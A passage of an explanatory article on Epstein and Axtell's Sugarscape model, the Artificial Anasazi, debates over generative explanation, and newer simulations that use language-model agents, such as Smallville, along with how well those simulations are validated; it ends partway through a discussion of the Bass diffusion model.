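# Sugarscape and artificial societies as a precedent for simulating worlds of AI agents

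## How Sugarscape works and what it produced

Sugarscape is a computer model of a small invented society. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell built it at the Brookings Institution and presented it in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996). Its inhabitants move around a grid, following a few short rules to find sugar, which grows more thickly in some places than in others. Further rules let them trade, lend, have children, catch diseases and kill one another. These rules produce very unequal wealth, a kind of market and two tribes at war. Sugarscape is the natural precedent for current simulations that replace the rules with large language models.

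### Where the model came from

In an agent-based model, the modeller specifies individuals and how they interact, then runs the simulation to see what the population does, without writing an equation for the population as a whole. The best-known early example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of ethnic segregation, which Moore (1999), in *Artificial Societies*, dates to 1971. Schelling ran it without a computer, by moving pennies and dimes around a checkerboard according to simple rules (MIT Technology Review, *Artifical Societies*, 1997). A coin with too few neighbours of its own kind moved to another square, which changed both the neighbourhood it left and the one it joined. Even a slight preference for one's own kind led to extreme segregation.

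The board becomes segregated even though no coin's rule requires it. Modellers call this emergence, the appearance of a population-level pattern that is not stated in any individual's rule or instruction.

An artificial society is an agent-based model of social life, with its own environment, inhabitants and rules. Moore traces the term to Builder and Bankes in 1991. Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, lists the usual features: agents who differ from one another, no central controller, an explicit space, interaction between neighbours, and (usually) simple rules that use only local information. The appendices to his later essay, *Inverse Generative Social Science*, reprint his 1992 memoranda to the president of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, about growing artificial societies from the bottom up.

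The book came out of the 2050 Project, a joint venture of Brookings, the Santa Fe Institute and the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation. The project aimed to identify the conditions for a sustainable global system in the middle of the twenty-first century and to design policies that would bring it about. That aim probably explains why the model's inhabitants live off a renewable resource and can breed past what it will support. The model represents no actual place, though, and *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025) classes it as a thought experiment. Sugarscape is also unusually broad, because it puts many plausible mechanisms on one landscape to see how they interact. *Aligning Simulation Models* contrasts it with Robert Axelrod's model of culture, which isolates a single mechanism so that a researcher can vary its settings extensively.

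### One time step

The landscape is a grid of 50 by 50 cells, or 51 by 51 in some later versions. Its edges wrap around, so an agent that leaves on the east side comes back on the west. Each cell has a fixed capacity for sugar, which is 4 units at two peaks and falls to 3, 2 and 1 in rings around them. American University course material describes a valley of scarce sugar between the peaks and a desert with no sugar around them.

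The inhabitants are rule-based agents: simulated individuals whose behaviour is a short, fixed, readable procedure. In the basic model an agent is little more than a position and three numbers. Runestone Academy's *Sugarscape*, a textbook reimplementation of the book's first experiments, starts with 400 agents at random positions and draws the numbers at random:

- a stock of sugar, between 5 and 25 units;
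- a metabolism, the sugar the agent burns per step, between 1 and 4;
- a vision, the number of cells it can see in each direction, between 1 and 6.

Words like "see", "eat" and "die" are shorthand for arithmetic on these numbers. One step of the simulation then runs as follows.

1. Each cell regains one unit of sugar, up to its capacity.
2. The program takes the agents one at a time, in random order. The agent whose turn it is looks north, south, east and west as far as its vision allows. It cannot see diagonally.
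3. It picks the unoccupied cell with the most sugar, or the nearest such cell if several tie, moves there and takes all the sugar.
4. It subtracts its metabolism from its stock. If the stock has reached zero, the agent dies and the program removes it.

*The Specification of Sugarscape* (Kehoe, 2015) notes that the book does not state an order for the rules, so the order is partly a later convention.

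A harvested cell regrows only one unit per step, so any agent with a metabolism above 1 will eventually starve if it stays where it is. It has to keep moving between cells that have had time to recover, and it competes with other agents for them. The landscape cannot feed 400 agents under these rules. In the textbook version, the population falls quickly, then more slowly, and levels off at around 250, the landscape's carrying capacity.

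Agents with poor vision or high metabolism are more likely to die. *Sugarscape* (Quinqueton, 2004), a set of slides on the book's second chapter, reports that average vision rose from 3.5 to 4.1 and average metabolism fell from 2.5 to 1.8. Deaths alone caused these changes, because at this stage no agent has had children and no agent's own vision or metabolism has improved.

Movement is perhaps the clearest example of emergence in Sugarscape. If all the agents start packed into the bottom left corner, they cross the grid in diagonal waves, although no agent can move diagonally. The agents in front take the sugar from nearby cells, so those behind must wait for it to grow back or look further ahead. The Centre for Interdisciplinary Science's *Complex Systems-Sugarscape*, a guide to a reimplementation from the University of Leicester, reports that the waves disappear when the starting block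 has only about 100 agents. The pattern therefore depends on crowding, which is a property of the population, not of any single agent.

### The inequality run

In the version described so far, an agent that survives the early crash is likely to live forever and accumulate sugar without limit, so the distribution of wealth never settles. To study inequality, Epstein and Axtell gave each agent a random maximum age between 60 and 100 steps. Whenever an agent died of hunger or old age, a new one appeared at a random place with random attributes and a starting supply of sugar. The population stayed at about 250, close to carrying capacity.

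They measured the outcome with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all hold the same, to 1, when one holds everything. For $n$ agents with wealth $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and mean wealth $\bar{x}$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference in holdings across all possible pairs of agents, divided by twice the mean holding. In a finite population its maximum is slightly below 1 (0.996 with 250 agents).

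Quinqueton reports that the Gini coefficient rose from 0.230 to 0.503, which means the average wealth gap between two agents grew from a little under half of average wealth to about equal to it. The initial inequality comes almost entirely from the random endowments, since a uniform draw of whole numbers from 5 to 25 has a Gini coefficient of about 0.233. The increase after that comes from running the rules.

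Two agents who each harvest 3 units a step can end up with very different wealth. One with a metabolism of 1 saves 2 units a step and has 160 after 80 steps, while one with a metabolism of 3 saves nothing. Peterson (1996), in *The Gods of Sugarscape*, a report for Science News, describes the rich as agents with superior vision and low metabolism who have also lived a long time. Among the poor, he found agents with low metabolism and short sight subsisting in the sugar badlands, unable to see the larger stocks just beyond their horizon. Age deserves more weight than it usually gets. Every newcomer starts with at most 25 units, so part of the measured inequality is only the difference between young and old, and would exist even if all agents foraged equally well.

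Runestone Academy's *Wealth Inequality* shows the shape of the distribution more clearly. It repeats the set-up with 250 agents for 500 steps, and the distribution hardly changes after about 200. By then, a quarter of the agents hold about 10 units or less, the median is about 20, three quarters hold 40 or less, and the richest agent has more than 150. The distribution has a long right tail, as real wealth data does, though this resemblance may not explain anything.

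### Trade

Trade requires a second good, spice. The landscape now has two sugar hills and two spice hills, one in each quadrant, as in the version that *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (2026) adapts from the book. Each agent has a separate metabolism for each good and dies if either stock runs out. Moving to wherever there is most sugar is no longer a sensible rule, since an agent with plenty of sugar but only one unit of spice is about to starve.

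A welfare function replaces it. With $w_1$ and $w_2$ for an agent's stocks of sugar and spice, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ for its metabolisms, welfare is

$$W = w_1^{\,m_1/(m_1+m_2)} \; w_2^{\,m_2/(m_1+m_2)}$$

The exponents give more weight to the good the agent consumes faster. Because the two stocks are multiplied together, a large amount of one cannot make up for almost none of the other. Agents now move to the free cell that would raise $W$ the most.

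The same function determines what an agent will pay. Its marginal rate of substitution is the amount of spice it would give up for one more unit of sugar, and it works out as

$$\text{MRS} = \frac{w_2/m_2}{w_1/m_1}$$

The numerator is the number of steps the agent's spice would last, and the denominator is the number of steps its sugar would last. An agent whose spice would last four times as long as its sugar will therefore trade up to about 4 units of spice for one unit of sugar.

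When two neighbours have different rates, both can gain by trading. The documentation of *Sugarscape Constant Growback Model with Traders*, an implementation in the modelling toolkit Mesa, describes the book's procedure. Spice flows from the agent with the higher rate to the agent with the lower one, and sugar flows back. The price $p$ is the geometric mean of the two rates. If $p$ is 1 or more, $p$ units of spice buy one unit of sugar; if it is less, one unit of spice buys $1/p$ units of sugar. The exchange goes through only if it makes both agents better off and does not reverse which of them has the higher rate, since that would turn the buyer of sugar into a seller. The pair then repeats the process with their new holdings.

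If two agents have equal metabolisms, each one's welfare is the square root of the product of its sugar and spice. Suppose agent A holds 4 sugar and 16 spice, and agent B holds 8 of each. Their marginal rates of substitution are 4 and 1 spice per sugar, and the price is $\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 2$ spice per sugar.

| | A: sugar, spice | B: sugar, spice | A's rate | B's rate | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
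| Start | 4, 16 | 8, 8 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| After one exchange | 5, 14 | 7, 10 | 2.8 | about 1.43 | about 8.37 |
| After two exchanges | 6, 12 | 6, 12 | 2 | 2 | about 8.49 |

The price stays at 2 for the second exchange, because 2.8 times 10/7 is again 4. The rates are then equal, so the pair has nothing left to gain from trading. (Mesa's code is slightly stricter than the written rule and also blocks any trade that would leave the two rates exactly equal, so this pair would stop after the first exchange.) The two exchanges leave the totals unchanged at 12 sugar and 24 spice, but each agent is now further from starving for lack of the good it was short of.

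The geometric mean is more practical than the ordinary average because it gives the same price whichever good the agents quote it in. In spice per sugar, the two rates are 4 and 1, and their geometric mean is 2. In sugar per spice, the rates are 1/4 and 1, and their geometric mean is 1/2, which is the same price. The ordinary averages are 2.5 spice per sugar and 0.625 sugar per spice, but the second is equivalent to 1.6 spice per sugar, not 2.5.

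The landscape supported more agents when they could trade. *Replacing Sugarscape* (Kremer-Herman and Gupta, 2023) cites the book's figures for trade and lending as a 10 to 25 percent increase in carrying capacity, though the paper's own reimplementation produced an increase of only about 3 percent. The Leicester version falls within the book's range, with roughly 115 survivors without trade and 130 with it. The extra survivors are agents who live on a hill of one good and would otherwise die for lack of the other. MIT Technology Review describes a harsher experiment in which Epstein and Axtell used a population with poor vision and high metabolism that repeatedly died out. Once its agents could trade, the population recovered and survived indefinitely, with long swings in size.

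Trade made wealth more unequal. In the rescued population, a few prosperous traders reproduced "with abandon" until there were too many of them for the landscape to support, and the cycle began again.

Textbook economics predicts that such a market will settle at an equilibrium, a single price at which supply equals demand and no worthwhile trade remains undone. Sugarscape comes close to this under special conditions. If agents live until they starve and their needs never change, the average price converges, even though each agent knows only its own rate and its neighbour's. In the Leicester version the price settles close to 1, as expected when the two goods are equally plentiful and agents need them equally on average. Slower regrowth of sugar pushes it up. Even then the equilibrium is incomplete, because an agent's ideal trading partner may be on the far side of the grid. The economist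 Leigh Tesfatsion, in her review of *Growing Artificial Societies*, points out that prices bunch around a level while some of the possible gains from trade go unrealised.

Prices stop settling when agents have finite lives and changing preferences. Tesfatsion reports persistently higher volatility, with random drift, once sexual reproduction and cultural transmission are added to trade. Convergence takes many rounds of local exchange, each bringing closer the rates at which two agents are willing to trade. Every death removes an agent whose rate had already moved towards the rest, and every newcomer brings a rate that no trade has yet changed. Shifting needs can also separate rates that earlier trades had brought together. Epstein told Peterson that this work "deeply challenged" the assumption that markets left to themselves allocate resources efficiently. That seems too strong. The runs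 show that convergence is fragile when traders can bargain only with neighbours. They are weaker evidence about markets with shops, brokers or posted prices, which the model lacks and which might carry information further.

### Children, loans and disease

Two fertile neighbours of opposite sex can have a child if each has at least as much sugar as it started life with and there is a free cell beside one of them. Each parent gives up half its starting amount, and the child inherits vision and metabolism, each from one parent or the other. Populations under this rule can swing between boom and crash, as they also do in descendants of the model such as the simulation of ancient Aksum in *Cooperation, Defection, and the Commons* (2026). If children also inherit their parents' sugar, average vision rises less than it otherwise would, because the inherited sugar keeps short-sighted agents alive.

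The credit rule lets agents lend sugar at interest to fertile neighbours who have too little to reproduce. Agents can lend if they are too old to have children or have more sugar than they need to have a child. A hierarchy forms, with agents who only lend at the top, agents who only borrow at the bottom and agents who do both in between.

A disease is a short string of 0s and 1s that passes between neighbours. An agent is immune to it if the agent's own, longer immune string contains that string. Until the agent is immune, each disease it carries adds 1 to its metabolism, and its immune string changes one digit at a time towards a match.

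### Tribes and combat

Group identity in Sugarscape is also a string of 0s and 1s, and the book calls these digits cultural tags. An agent with more 0s belongs to the Blue tribe and one with more 1s to the Red. The string has an odd length, so there are no ties. A child inherits each tag from one parent or the other, but its tags can later change through contact with neighbours. On its turn, an agent picks a neighbour and a position on the string at random, and if their tags differ there, the neighbour's tag flips to match the agent's. The tags don't represent anything, and an agent's tribe doesn't affect where it may move until combat begins.

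The combat rule replaces the ordinary movement rule. In Kehoe's transcription, an agent looks along the four directions as before but may now consider occupied cells. It rules out cells that hold a member of its own tribe or a member of the other tribe richer than itself. Each remaining cell is worth the sugar on it plus the wealth of any occupant, up to a fixed cap. The agent then rules out cells where it would be open to retaliation, moves to the nearest of the most valuable cells left, and collects its value. Any occupant dies and is removed from the simulation.

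Retaliation depends on what the attacker would be worth afterwards. Suppose a Red agent with 20 sugar sees a cell with 3 sugar on it and a Blue agent who holds 12. With a cap of 10, the cell is worth 13 and the attacker would come away with 33. If another Blue agent within range holds 40, the cell is out of bounds. If the richest Blue agent nearby holds 25, the attack may go ahead, even though that agent is richer than the attacker is now, because the loot has closed the gap. So the cap does two jobs. Raising it makes killing more profitable and also makes it safer. The rule protects poor agents who stand near a rich member of their tribe and leaves isolated ones exposed. (The book does not specify whether the check covers agents visible from the attacker's present cell or from the target cell. Kehoe assumes the target.)

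Different combat settings produced very different outcomes. In some runs the tribes quickly separated into segregated colonies, each holding its own sugar peak, and in others one tribe wiped out the other. It is hard to say which settings led to which outcome, because Moore, who wanted to build on these experiments, found that the book does not record the attributes that changed between runs. The combat rule builds in hostility between tribes by permitting attacks between them and forbidding attacks within them, but no rule specifies where the agents end up or which tribe survives, so those are the results that emerged.

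Epstein and Axtell combined most of these pieces in what they called a "proto-history" of civilisation. Agents begin scattered over the two-peaked landscape and gather into two culturally distinct tribes, one around each peak. As the tribes grow, they spread into the poor land between the peaks and meet there. They fight and also convert each other's members by flipping their tags, so a tribe can shrink without any of its agents dying. Some runs alternate between violent expansion and long peaceful stretches. In others, the population thins out until reproduction fails, or grows until it has stripped the landscape of resources.

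## The view that growing a society explains it

Epstein and Axtell thought that growing an artificial history on a computer, such as Sugarscape's proto-history, could help to explain real ones. Three years after the book, Epstein made the claim exact, arguing that to explain how a norm or a stable price came about, one has to show how varied individuals could have produced it by acting independently and dealing mostly with their neighbours. His method was to build an agent-based model and see whether the pattern appeared. He called this approach generative. It explains a social pattern by showing that specified individual behaviour is enough to produce it.

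### Necessary, but not sufficient

Epstein's motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." He also writes it in logical notation:

$$\forall x\,(\neg Gx \supset \neg Ex)$$

If nobody has grown a pattern $x$ ($\neg Gx$), then nobody has explained how it emerged ($\neg Ex$). Growing a pattern is therefore necessary for explaining it.

The motto applies only to how patterns form. If everyone in a country drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left, which is a good explanation of why the custom lasts. Economists call this situation a Nash equilibrium. Proving that the custom is stable doesn't explain how drivers settled on the right in the first place.

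Epstein does not claim the converse, that growing a pattern is enough to explain it. Rules that generate a pattern are only a "candidate explanation", and perhaps a poor one. His example is Barnsley's fern, a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern. It draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, which is not how real ferns grow. If several sets of rules produce the same pattern equally well, researchers have to find out, possibly through experiments in a psychology laboratory, which set describes how people behave.

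Axtell and Farmer (2025) describe the method in similar terms in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*. They call each run of a model a "sufficiency theorem", meaning that if agents start in certain states and follow certain rules, they will be in certain new states after a given number of interactions. The theorem is true of the program, but whether it is also true of a society depends on whether people follow anything like those rules.

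The main objection to generative explanation is that very different rules can grow the same pattern. In Schelling's checkerboard model, segregation results from a mild preference for neighbours of one's own kind. A city can also become segregated because the law or mortgage lenders keep one group out of certain districts, and the resulting map may look much the same. Growing the pattern on a checkerboard therefore doesn't establish which of these happened in Chicago. Epstein saw the problem but thought that most of the social sciences had so few generative accounts that having too many would be "an embarrassment of riches". That was a fair answer in 1999, but it is less reassuring for patterns such as inequality, which modellers can now grow in several ways.

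### Inequality among identical agents

Sugarscape's rich tend to have sharp vision and low metabolism, so differences in ability could explain why wealth is unequal. Stevenson (2021), in *Population and Inequality Dynamics in Simple Economies*, removed those differences. All his agents see six cells and, in the runs that allow saving, burn 3 units of sugar a step. He also replaced the sugar hills with a uniform landscape, where every cell holds up to 4 units and regrows 1 per step. Agents start with no sugar and reproduce alone, and the population grows from a single founder.

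Wealth still became unequal. How unequal depended mainly on how easily agents could reproduce:

| Chance of a birth per step, if sugar and space allow | Sugar cost of a birth | Gini coefficient | Mean age (steps) | Total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 40 | 0.33 | 2,261 | 16,608 |
| 1 in 85 | 0 | 0.53 | 443 | 4,861 |
| 1 in 10 | 0 | 0.65 | 13 | 509 |
| 1 in 85, at step 6,000 | 0 | 0.78 | 1,327 | 17,132 |

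The first three rows describe populations that had settled down. In the third, agents breed fast and die young, and none holds more than five units of sugar, so the high Gini coefficient measures inequality among very poor agents. The first population is, surprisingly, both the richest and the most equal of the three, even though each birth destroys 40 units of sugar. Stevenson suggests that fewer deaths may compensate for the sugar lost in births.

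The last row comes from the same economy as the second, measured before it had settled. Its early agents harvested a landscape with few other agents on it and built up fortunes of as much as 400 units. The population soon reached carrying capacity, but inequality stayed high until the last of these early agents died, around step 35,000.

A Gini coefficient as high as the original run's 0.503 therefore does not require differences in ability. Stevenson's agents were all identical, as were his cells, so the inequality came only from chance and the time and place of each agent's birth. Ability may still have contributed in the original run, because Stevenson changed many other things too. In particular, he removed the maximum age, so his agents could save for thousands of steps, while Epstein and Axtell's could save for at most 100. A cleaner test would repeat the original inequality run with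 the same vision and metabolism for every agent and no other changes.

A matching Gini coefficient is weak evidence in any case. In a follow-up study, *Local Sharing and Sociality Effects on Wealth Inequality*, Stevenson (2023) had agents who were about to starve take what they needed from a richer neighbour. Total wealth fell by half, and there were more poor agents and fewer rich ones, but the Gini coefficient did not capture the change.

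### The Artificial Anasazi

Sugarscape can't be compared with a historical record, but its creators later worked with archaeologists on a model of a real society. *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, 2002) simulated Long House Valley, 96 square kilometres of what is now the Navajo reservation in northeastern Arizona. Maize farmers lived there until about 1300, when they all left. Archaeologists call these farmers the Kayenta Anasazi, and they were among the ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples.

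The model combines a reconstructed landscape with invented inhabitants. The team used tree rings, pollen and sediments to estimate how much maize each hectare could have produced in each year from 400 to 1400, and took the number and location of the houses from archaeological surveys. Each agent is a household of five that needs 800 kg of maize a year and can store enough for two years. If its stores and expected harvest won't last through the coming year, the household looks for the nearest free plot that could feed it, then for somewhere to live close by. If there is none, it leaves the valley.

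An earlier version had produced far too many people, and when the team changed the households' characteristics to reduce the number, the population collapsed too soon. For the 2002 version they let households vary in lifespan, fertility and how often they split to form new ones. They also made the average harvest and its variability adjustable. That gave them eight numbers to set, and they searched for the values that kept the simulated number of households closest to the archaeological estimate.

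The best run follows the estimated population through its rises and falls between 800 and 1300, with too few households for the first 200 years and somewhat too many at the peak just after 1100. A model with eight adjustable numbers ought to fit one curve fairly well. The settlement map is better evidence because the search used only the total population. Simulated settlements cluster along the boundaries between types of land and move north over the centuries, as the real ones did, although how closely their exact locations match varies from year to year.

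The model did not reproduce the abandonment of the valley. *Life with the artificial Anasazi*, Diamond's (2002) commentary in Nature, identified this as the main discrepancy. The real valley was empty by 1300, while in the simulation a smaller but substantial population could have lived on in the north. Axtell and colleagues took this as a clue to how much social causes mattered, since some people who could have stayed evidently left. Perhaps too few remained to keep their institutions alive. The team also suggested epidemic disease as a possible cause. But their inference depends on the rest of the model. If the reconstructed harvests are too high for those decades, correcting them would shrink the gap without any social cause.

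### Whether the fit explains the history

Axtell and colleagues concluded that their environmental account "goes a long way toward explaining this history". The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff (2009), in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, denies that it is a causal explanation. He compares it with a simulated car crash. Engineers divide the car into small cells, measure the properties of each and apply well-confirmed laws of motion, so their simulation can explain why a windscreen broke. Nobody has confirmed the rules that the model's Anasazi households follow. The real people are long dead and left no documents about how they made their decisions. The team relied on studies of later farming communities, but those communities differ widely in how they share and cooperate. Experiments on living people would not settle the matter either, because the model's households follow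 the same rules whether they are settling an empty valley, crowding it or leaving it, and real people may not.

That leaves the fit itself, which counts for little if many other rules would fit equally well. Grüne-Yanoff's example of this is mistaken, because he cites a version with individuals in place of households, which Axtell and colleagues had only proposed. Their published settings support his argument better. The best single run had households dying between the ages of 26 and 32 or between 30 and 39, depending on how they measured the error, yet the population curves were very similar. Epstein saw having many possible explanations as an embarrassment of riches, but Grüne-Yanoff sees it as a problem. He argues that reducing the possible causes of an event to two or three is progress, but listing thousands of them is not.

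He accepts that such models may offer a possible functional analysis, which explains how the abilities of the parts could produce the behaviour of the whole without claiming to identify the real causes. He thinks the Anasazi model fails to provide even a possible functional analysis, because nothing in it produces the final exodus.

The best reply is that his standard would rule out most causal explanation in the social sciences. Historians seldom have confirmed laws of behaviour, but they still explain famines and migrations by identifying some of the causes. A causal explanation can be incomplete. This seems right, and it means that part of the Anasazi model still counts as an explanation. Nobody doubts that people need food or that drought reduces a maize harvest, though the model's account of households' decisions is doubtful.

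Those decisions matter rather little. Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and compared it with a much cruder one, in which the population equals the number of households the land could feed. The fit depends on two settings that adjust this carrying capacity, and the households' behaviour adds only a modest improvement. In the settings that gave the best average fit, every household has the same probability of splitting, although Axtell and colleagues had called variety among agents crucial to their result. The average harvest in those settings is only 60 percent of its original value. The food supply probably explains much of the rise and fall of the valley's population, but one could have learned most of that without growing a society.

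### Repeating the experiments

When a paper claims that certain rules are enough to grow a pattern, other researchers need to know exactly what the rules were. Janssen found that the Anasazi paper describes households using up their maize month by month, while the program works in whole years. He had the original code, so he could follow that instead of the paper's description.

Kremer-Herman and Gupta had less information to work from with Sugarscape, because the book's documentation is too incomplete to recover the starting configuration of any particular run. They found no earlier public version that covered the whole book, so they wrote one. They report reproducing 17 of the book's examples, including migration, combat, trade and disease. Like the book, they judged success by describing what the population did, so a match means similar behaviour rather than identical figures.

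They then repeated three experiments from 20 more random starting points. In all 20 runs, agents with good vision migrated when the dry season alternated between the north and south of the landscape. Shortening the fertile period produced the book's large population swings in 16 runs. The disease experiment gave the expected result in 18. In the other two, disease killed everyone, whereas the book describes populations that either eradicate it or survive with it.

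They could not reproduce the book's large gain in carrying capacity from trade and lending. Their best run gained only 5 percent, and in a few runs capacity fell slightly. They suspect the book leaves out details of the set-up. Their own program also lets agents hold fractions of a unit, which makes more trades possible. Anyone would expect trade to keep more agents alive, so the informative part of the result was the size of the gain, which seems to depend on choices the book does not record.

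### Standing in economics

Almost thirty years after Sugarscape, its co-author Robert Axtell accepts that mainstream economists make little use of agent-based models. He and Farmer think this should change, though they present the models mostly as a complement to conventional ones. Some of their best examples come from finance, where agent-based models have helped explain why large price movements come in clusters and how trouble spreads from one institution to another. Managers at the Nasdaq stock exchange used one to study the effects of decimal prices before introducing them. Such models are standard in epidemic control, but economic policymakers have used them much less.

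The review also acknowledges that economists still do not know how to generate the market-clearing prices of textbook theory from the bottom up, a question that Sugarscape's traders raised.

Axtell and Farmer distinguish models that illustrate a mechanism, as Sugarscape does, from models that reproduce totals, as the Anasazi model does. A third kind uses data on individual people or firms to set the rules. Such data could help researchers choose among rules that all produce the same pattern, much as Epstein hoped laboratory experiments would. This work is still at an early stage, and each detail added to a model means more parameters to estimate.

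## The view that language models make better simulated people

Grüne-Yanoff objected that nobody had confirmed the rules the Anasazi households followed. Many rule-based agents have the same weakness, because modellers often write the rules from intuition. The rules also leave out much of what people do. Sugarscape's traders don't remember how earlier partners treated them, and its agents change tribe when a digit flips, without anyone persuading them. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out that agent-based models rarely include beliefs, memories or storytelling, and count this among the reasons social scientists have been slow to adopt such models.

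A large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, seems to offer a way round both problems. The simulation describes an agent's situation in words, and the model replies with an action instead of following a fixed rule. The agent can therefore hold a conversation or deal with a burning breakfast without anyone having written rules for either. Proponents hope that human writing will supply the realistic behaviour that modellers used to invent.

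### Twenty-five agents in a village

The field began with *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which put 25 agents in a simulated village called Smallville. Each agent had a one-paragraph biography, and GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, generated the agents' actions over two simulated days.

The main difficulty was memory. A language model works only from the text in front of it, and an agent's whole history was too long to include every time. The program therefore kept a list of everything each agent had observed and scored the entries to decide which to show the model:

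$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Recency falls by half a percent for every simulated hour since the program last retrieved the entry. The language model rates an event's importance from 1 to 10 when it happens (tidying a room got 2, asking someone out got 8). Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the present situation. The program rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1 so that they count equally. An old memory can therefore outrank a recent one if it is important and relevant enough.

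Two or three times a day, the program also prompted the model to reflect. The model reviewed the agent's latest 100 memories, proposed questions they might answer, and drew general conclusions, which the program added to the list of memories. Reflection changed some decisions. When the researchers asked an agent called Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, the version without reflection chose the dormitory neighbour he passed most often, while the version with reflection chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

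The last part was planning. Without a plan, the model would have Klaus eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, since lunch was a plausible answer each time. The program therefore asked the model for an outline of the day, then broke it into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Agents could still change their plans when something happened.

The researchers tested the design by interviewing the agents after the two days, then asking the same questions with parts of the design disabled. They also hired crowdworkers to watch a replay of an agent's life and answer in its voice. One hundred evaluators ranked the answers by believability. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system similar to chess ratings that was made for video-game players.

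| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two rows, so each part of the design seems to help. Beating the crowdworkers is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers meant them as a check on basic competence and had to replace four of the 25 sets of answers that were incoherent or out of character. Every version drew on memories from the same run of the full design, so the test doesn't show how a village of simpler agents would have behaved.

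The best-known result involves a Valentine's Day party. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding the party at a café, and gave another, Maria, a crush on an agent named Klaus. By the end of the run, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party, including Isabella, and the researchers traced each agent's knowledge to a conversation in its memory. Five of the 12 invited agents came, including Maria and Klaus. Of the seven who didn't, three had other commitments and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

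The guests had no instruction to spread the news, so its spread was emergent in the same sense as Sugarscape's diagonal waves. Its cause is much harder to identify. A reader can work out from Sugarscape's movement rule why crowding produces waves. Smallville's agents may have passed on the invitation because people do that, or because developers train language models to be agreeable. Park and colleagues noticed that the agents were too cooperative. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, and over time she took on other agents' interests as her own.

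### Smallville's ancestry

Park and colleagues do not present Smallville as a descendant of Sugarscape, though it looks like one. They begin by asking how to make an "interactive artificial society", but the predecessors they credit are the game The Sims, research on believable game characters, and cognitive architectures, which are programs that combine memory, perception and action in one system. They cite no work by Epstein or Axtell. Park's team wanted characters that people would find convincing, while Epstein and Axtell wanted simple rules that would generate a social pattern.

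Sugarscape is a precedent for Smallville, but there is little sign that Sugarscape influenced it. Later papers did connect Sugarscape to language-model agents. Masumori and Ikegami put such agents in a Sugarscape-style world in 2025, and *Too human to model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2026) cites Epstein and Axtell's book as an example of simulation meant to distil mechanisms.

### How closely the models match people

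Characters can be believable without behaving as real people would. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend the method by citing comparisons with human data. In the largest comparison, Hewitt and others asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. Its predictions accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the experiments' average effects, after an adjustment for measurement error.

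A 2024 study by Park and others compared simulations with the particular people they were based on. The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans and gave a language model each transcript, so that it could answer surveys as that person would. The simulations matched people's answers 85 percent as often as people gave the same answers when surveyed twice, two weeks apart. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, for example, the simulations would have gotten 68 percent right.

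These are strong results, but they concern the responses of individuals. In an artificial society, agents respond to one another over many rounds, and small errors could build up. OASIS, a social media simulation that Larooij and Törnberg describe, reproduced people's tendency to follow an earlier like or dislike on a comment, but its agents conformed more than people do.

Language models can also be too uniform. In one game, each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more if the number is exactly one below the opponent's. People's choices vary, with a median of 17, but the language models tested almost always chose 19 or 20. A society of such agents would lack the variety that Epstein considered a basic feature of agent-based models.

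Anthis and colleagues list this lack of diversity among five challenges that they consider tractable. The others are inaccurate portrayals of particular groups, excessive agreeableness, human-like answers produced by unhuman mechanisms, and failure in unfamiliar situations. Their simpler remedies include giving the model a long interview with a person instead of a label such as "40-year-old Hispanic man", which invites a stereotype, and asking it to predict the person's behaviour as an expert would instead of playing the part. For now, they recommend such simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false ones.

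### Believability in place of validation

Validation means testing whether a simulation represents its real target accurately enough for its purpose. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers that used interacting language-model agents to represent human behaviour, and found that validation was often weak. Twelve papers relied mainly on the judgement of researchers, crowdworkers or other language models. Fourteen relied mainly on a resemblance to some well-known social pattern. Only 12 used human data as a main check. The counts overlap because a few papers used more than one method.

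Park and colleagues are only partly to blame for this. They measured believability because they wanted believable characters, and they warned designers against substituting generative agents for real people. It is a mistake to treat believability as evidence about society. A simulated village where everyone is polite and nobody refuses an invitation may convince an evaluator but be a poor guide to how rumours spread.

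Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make the old problems of agent-based modelling worse. Nobody can read a model's billions of parameters the way one can read Sugarscape's rules, and the same prompt can produce different actions. The model's training data may also include the outcome being simulated. In WarAgent, one of the simulations they review, agents represented countries in conflict, and researchers compared the resulting alliances with history. A good match might come from history books in the training data, in which case it would not show how alliances form.

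### Too human to model

Even a perfectly realistic agent might be the wrong tool, because a model is useful partly for what it leaves out. Zeng and colleagues make this argument with a thought experiment about the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads. If $F$ is the share of people who already have the product, the share who adopt it in the next step is

$$f = (p + qF)(1 - F)$$

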